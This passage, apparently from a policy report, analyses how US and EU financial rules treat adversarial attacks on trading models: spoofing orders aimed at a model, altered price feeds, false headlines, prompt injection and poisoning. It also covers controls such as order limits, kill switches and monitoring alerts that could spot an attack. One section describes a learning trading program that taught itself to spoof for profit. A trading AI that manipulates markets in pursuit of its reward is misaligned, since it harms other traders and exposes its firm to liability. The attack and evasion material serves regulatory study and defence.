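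General rules are the right starting point for signals in transit, but attack tests are still needed where an attacker can change the signal before authentication. Regulators could close much of that gap by asking for test results at several stated attack budgets, without setting a pass mark. Researchers could also repeat the survey by Elnawawy and colleagues on devices authorised since March 2023 to find out whether makers now assess the equipment that supplies data to their devices.

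## What financial regulators ask for

Financial law addresses attacks on trading models indirectly, through market-abuse rules, which punish people who mislead a market, and rules on trading systems, which require firms to control their own software. The main US and EU rules on algorithmic trading don't mention adversarial inputs. Whether an attack is illegal therefore depends on the method, and a firm's duty to prepare for one has to come from general requirements on testing and controls.

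### Three ways to mislead a model

Section 747 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans spoofing in the US, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The ban covers futures and swaps on regulated platforms, but not shares. For shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on older bans on fraud and manipulation, which mainly target deceiving other traders or luring them into trading. Goldblum and colleagues computed their misleading orders for Nasdaq shares, so the 2010 ban would not apply to their attack, though it could apply to the same method in futures.

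The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, covers shares and derivatives. Under the regulation, an order can be manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, "false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an artificial level. *Algorithmic Trading* (2026), a guide to the EU rules by the consultancy iason, notes that the rules also cover abuse by automated systems.

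| Conduct | US spoofing ban | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Placing orders in order to cancel them | Covered, if the trader intended to cancel | Covered, if the orders send a misleading signal |
| Placing real orders chosen to mislead a model | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
| Altering a data feed | Not covered | Perhaps covered, if it affects the market price |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the US ban on spoofing. Under its 2013 guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority*, a single instance can violate the ban, and the agency doesn't have to show that the trader meant to manipulate the market. One of the guidance's examples of spoofing is placing several orders to make the market look deeper than it is. The ban applies whether those orders fool a person or a model, and it has no minimum order size, so orders worth 1% of the book are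 not exempt.

Some firms asked the CFTC to exempt an order from counting as spoofing if other traders had a chance to accept it. The final guidance contains no such exemption, and even a partly filled order can count as spoofing. But small orders would make the intent harder to prove. Honest traders often cancel orders too, so the CFTC looks at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how often the orders fill.

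The US ban on spoofing probably doesn't cover someone who makes small real purchases to push up a robot's prices, as the two Norwegian day traders did, because a trader who is happy for every order to execute has no intent to cancel. One of the CFTC's examples of spoofing is placing orders to create artificial price movements, but it presumably assumes an intent to cancel too. US authorities would have to use broader rules against manipulation to act against such trades.

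The EU wording fits this case better. It exempts traders who had legitimate reasons and followed a practice that a national regulator has formally accepted. The informal market acceptance that helped the Norwegian day traders in court would probably not qualify.

Spoofing involves placing orders, so altering a data feed does not count as spoofing. The EU regulation also covers other deceptive behaviour that affects a price, so it might apply if false data led a large fund to buy heavily. It might not apply if the attack only makes one small account lose money, because the market price may not move. Laws against fraud and computer intrusion are a more direct way to prosecute someone who alters a feed, including a dishonest broker who sends clients false prices.

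### Programs that learn to spoof

If a trader commissions a program to place decoy orders, as Michael Coscia did, the design itself is evidence of intent. It is less clear how the law applies to a program that learns to spoof by itself. In the simulation by Tsaknaki and colleagues, a learning program found a profitable way to manipulate the market without being instructed to. Suppose a firm rewards a program only for profit, and the program learns to place large buy orders, sell at the resulting higher price and then cancel the buy orders, though nobody at the firm planned the cancellations.

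The CFTC treats an order as spoofing only if the trader intended to cancel it, and says that recklessness is not enough. A firm that never noticed its program had learned to place large orders and cancel them has therefore probably not broken the spoofing ban. That defence gets weaker once someone reads the records. If 40% of the program's small sell orders fill but only 0.1% of its large buy orders do, and the firm keeps running the program, a court could infer that the firm now intends the cancellations.

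The law also bans conduct that is "of the character of" spoofing, but the CFTC's guidance requires intent there too, so this wording may not cover the program's behaviour. *Was that trader really 'spoofing'* (2016), an article by the law firm Thompson Coburn, reports that defendants had failed to persuade courts that the ban was too vague. It suggests they might do better to argue about what "the intent to cancel" means, including when an algorithm does the trading.

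Other US futures rules do cover recklessness. One bans reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period, when the settlement price is set. The CFTC counts conduct as reckless if it falls so far below ordinary care that it is hard to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Regulation 180.1 prohibits reckless as well as intentional deception. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois discussed it alongside the spoofing ban in *CFTC v. Oystacher*. A firm that never checked its program for manipulation and ignored the exchange's warnings might be reckless under the CFTC's definition.

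Under the EU regulation, the program's orders can count as manipulation because of their effect, even if nobody intended that effect. Intent matters more for criminal penalties, because EU law requires most member states to make serious manipulation a crime when it is intentional, but doesn't require them to do so when it is unintentional.

### Controls on trading software

A firm whose model is fooled may have failed to control its own trading, even though it usually hasn't manipulated the market. In the US, the SEC's 2010 market access rule requires brokers that send orders to an exchange, for themselves or their clients, to block orders that exceed credit or capital limits or have an obviously wrong price or size. Brokers must review these controls every year. A hedge fund that trades through a broker is subject to the broker's limits.

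The EU has more detailed rules, in a law called MiFID II and technical standards called RTS 6. ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, explains them in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Many of the rules it describes are binding, although the briefing itself is not. The rules on algorithmic trading apply when software decides the timing, price or size of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. They don't apply if the model only suggests an opportunity and a person decides everything else.

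Firms must set "hard blocks" that reject orders above fixed limits on price, value, volume, number of messages and repeated execution. Traders can't override these blocks by themselves or get round them by splitting an order into smaller ones. When firms set the limits, ESMA also wants them to consider the full range of signals an AI model might produce.

Hard blocks limit the damage from a huge mistaken order, but they would probably miss the price-feed attack by Nehemya and colleagues, because each order could be of normal size and at the market price. Only the direction of the trades would look odd. Suppose a firm makes 60 trades a day, and its model normally predicts rises and falls equally often. The firm would expect about 30 purchases, with a standard deviation of about 3.9 if the predictions were independent. If the model predicts a rise 92% of the time, the firm makes about 55 purchases,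 more than six standard deviations above normal. Real market trends also produce runs of purchases, so the firm would have to base its alarm threshold on its own trading history.

EU trading firms must already monitor their algorithms in real time, and they could use this monitoring to check for attacks. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must take part. Firms must also have a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so it helps only if someone notices the attack early.

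The testing rules are less useful against small perturbations. In a stress test, a firm must show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the past six months. A price change of 0.02% adds no messages or trades, so passing the test doesn't show that the model can withstand one. Firms must also analyse how their algorithms behave in different scenarios. An attack would be a sensible scenario to include, but ESMA doesn't suggest one.

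ESMA recommends that firms consider a new test after retraining a learned component or replacing a data feed. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to an untested change in the model's output. A firm is also responsible for algorithms it gets from others, including any forecasting model it downloads.

The briefing has little about false data. For firms that don't use algorithmic trading, it suggests a warning when a data feed is out of date. That warning would catch a frozen price, but not a false one with a current timestamp.

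ESMA also confirms that AI-based trading is not on the EU AI Act's high-risk list, although the list is reviewed every year. Trading models are therefore exempt from Article 15, which covers adversarial examples. A model that assesses a person's creditworthiness is normally high-risk, so the Act could require a bank to protect its lending model against adversarial inputs but not its trading model. *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading* argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems may be better than MiFID II's rules for trading algorithms, and for adversarial inputs they are better, at least as written.

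### Model-risk guidance for banks

US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers traditional statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, such as a neural network that reads an order book. It does not cover a language-model agent that reads news and places trades, and it is not aimed at hedge funds or independent trading firms.

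*Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, doesn't mention adversarial inputs. Banks can't be criticised simply for not following it, but regulators can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The bulletin says the OCC and other agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

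Some of the recommended checks could still reveal a weakness to attack. The guidance suggests assessing the quality of a model's inputs and having independent experts challenge its design. Those experts could reasonably ask how much the output changes when someone deliberately alters the data. Banks should also look for models that depend on the same data or methods, because one fault could affect them all. An attack that transfers between models would exploit the same dependence.

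Another recommended check is to compare a model's forecasts with actual outcomes. This could easily miss an attack like Luszczynski's, which changed the forecast trend but barely changed the average error.

### Warnings about herding and warnings about attacks

Most official warnings about AI in trading concern herding, in which many systems react to the same event in the same way and amplify the price move. Herding can happen without an attacker. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says risks from AI are likely to grow, possibly quickly, and asks for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In April, the Bank told a parliamentary committee that it was already running simulations. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the simulations will focus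 on herding.

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could make markets more volatile in a crisis if they respond to the same triggers. She said trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden also asked whether regulators need a kill switch for the whole market, since existing ones each stop only one firm.

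Adrian (2026), speaking for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at the same forum, said kill switches and trading pauses may work less well where trading is private or spread across many venues. Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets* reports that the IMF also warned that trading agents might keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide without agreeing with each other to do so. That would harm other traders, but it isn't an attack on a model.

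Warnings about deliberate attacks mostly concern hacking or false text. Breeden's most immediate concern was that AI would help criminals break into financial systems, and she didn't discuss tampering with a trading model's inputs. Techyes' *Autonomous ai could crash trading markets*, which covers an earlier Bank of England report, mentions attackers who manipulate financial AI to launder money. That could involve an evasion attack, but on a model that looks for suspicious payments rather than a trading model.

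A-Team Insight reports that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, suggested supervisors collect data on attacks such as model poisoning and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model reads. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of voluntary proposals published for comment in June, recommends keeping the data that AI systems use accurate and secure, and including AI-related cyber attacks in security exercises. Such an exercise could easily include a false price feed.

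In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other US House Democrats wrote to the SEC's chairman about brokers that let customers connect AI agents to their accounts. They asked whether the SEC had studied the risk of herding and, separately, whether it had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information, rumours or prompt injection. They also asked about limits on orders and positions. They requested answers by 31 July, but *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), reported finding no public reply by 13 August.

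Herding and attacks need different tests. A regulator can study herding by giving many agents the same realistic news and watching how they trade together. A single firm can't do this well, because it doesn't know how its competitors' models behave, but it can attack its own model by searching for the input that causes the most damage. The two dangers can also combine, as when a false headline set off Wang and Saxena's simulated crash.

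### What a trading firm can be asked to show

Supervisors can already ask a firm for several kinds of evidence, and clients or investors can request the same documents before trusting it with their money.

| Evidence | Basis | What it shows about an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Test records, including after retraining or a new data feed | EU rules | Whether the firm checks how changes affect the model |
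| Order limits, and how often they block an order | EU rules; similar limits for US brokers | The largest single order a fooled model could send |
| Monitoring alerts and a test of the kill switch | EU rules | How quickly the firm could stop trading |
| Yearly self-assessment that covers the use of AI | EU rules, as ESMA reads them | Whether the firm knows which strategies depend on learned models |
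| List of models and reports on their weaknesses | Voluntary US guidance for large banks | Which models share data or methods |
| Results of attacks on the firm's own models | No specific rule | Which false inputs change its trades, and at what cost |

Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes a new set of voluntary tools from IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, to guide supervisors' questions about AI. The tools cover every stage of an AI system's life and every type of system, from older machine learning to agents.

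A supervisor could ask EU firms to include adversarial attacks in the scenario analysis they already do. A firm could replay past market data with an added false pattern that would get through its data filters, starting the pattern at different times so that the result doesn't depend on perfect timing. It should keep its usual order limits on and report the change in its trades, positions and losses as well as in its model's accuracy.

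Suppose the attack makes the firm buy up to its limit of 50,000 shares at $100 each. The firm also has a rule that stops new orders once it has lost $40,000. If the price then falls by 2%, the firm loses $100,000, because the rule doesn't sell the shares it already holds. To keep the loss from a 2% fall within $40,000, the firm would have to limit the position to 20,000 shares.
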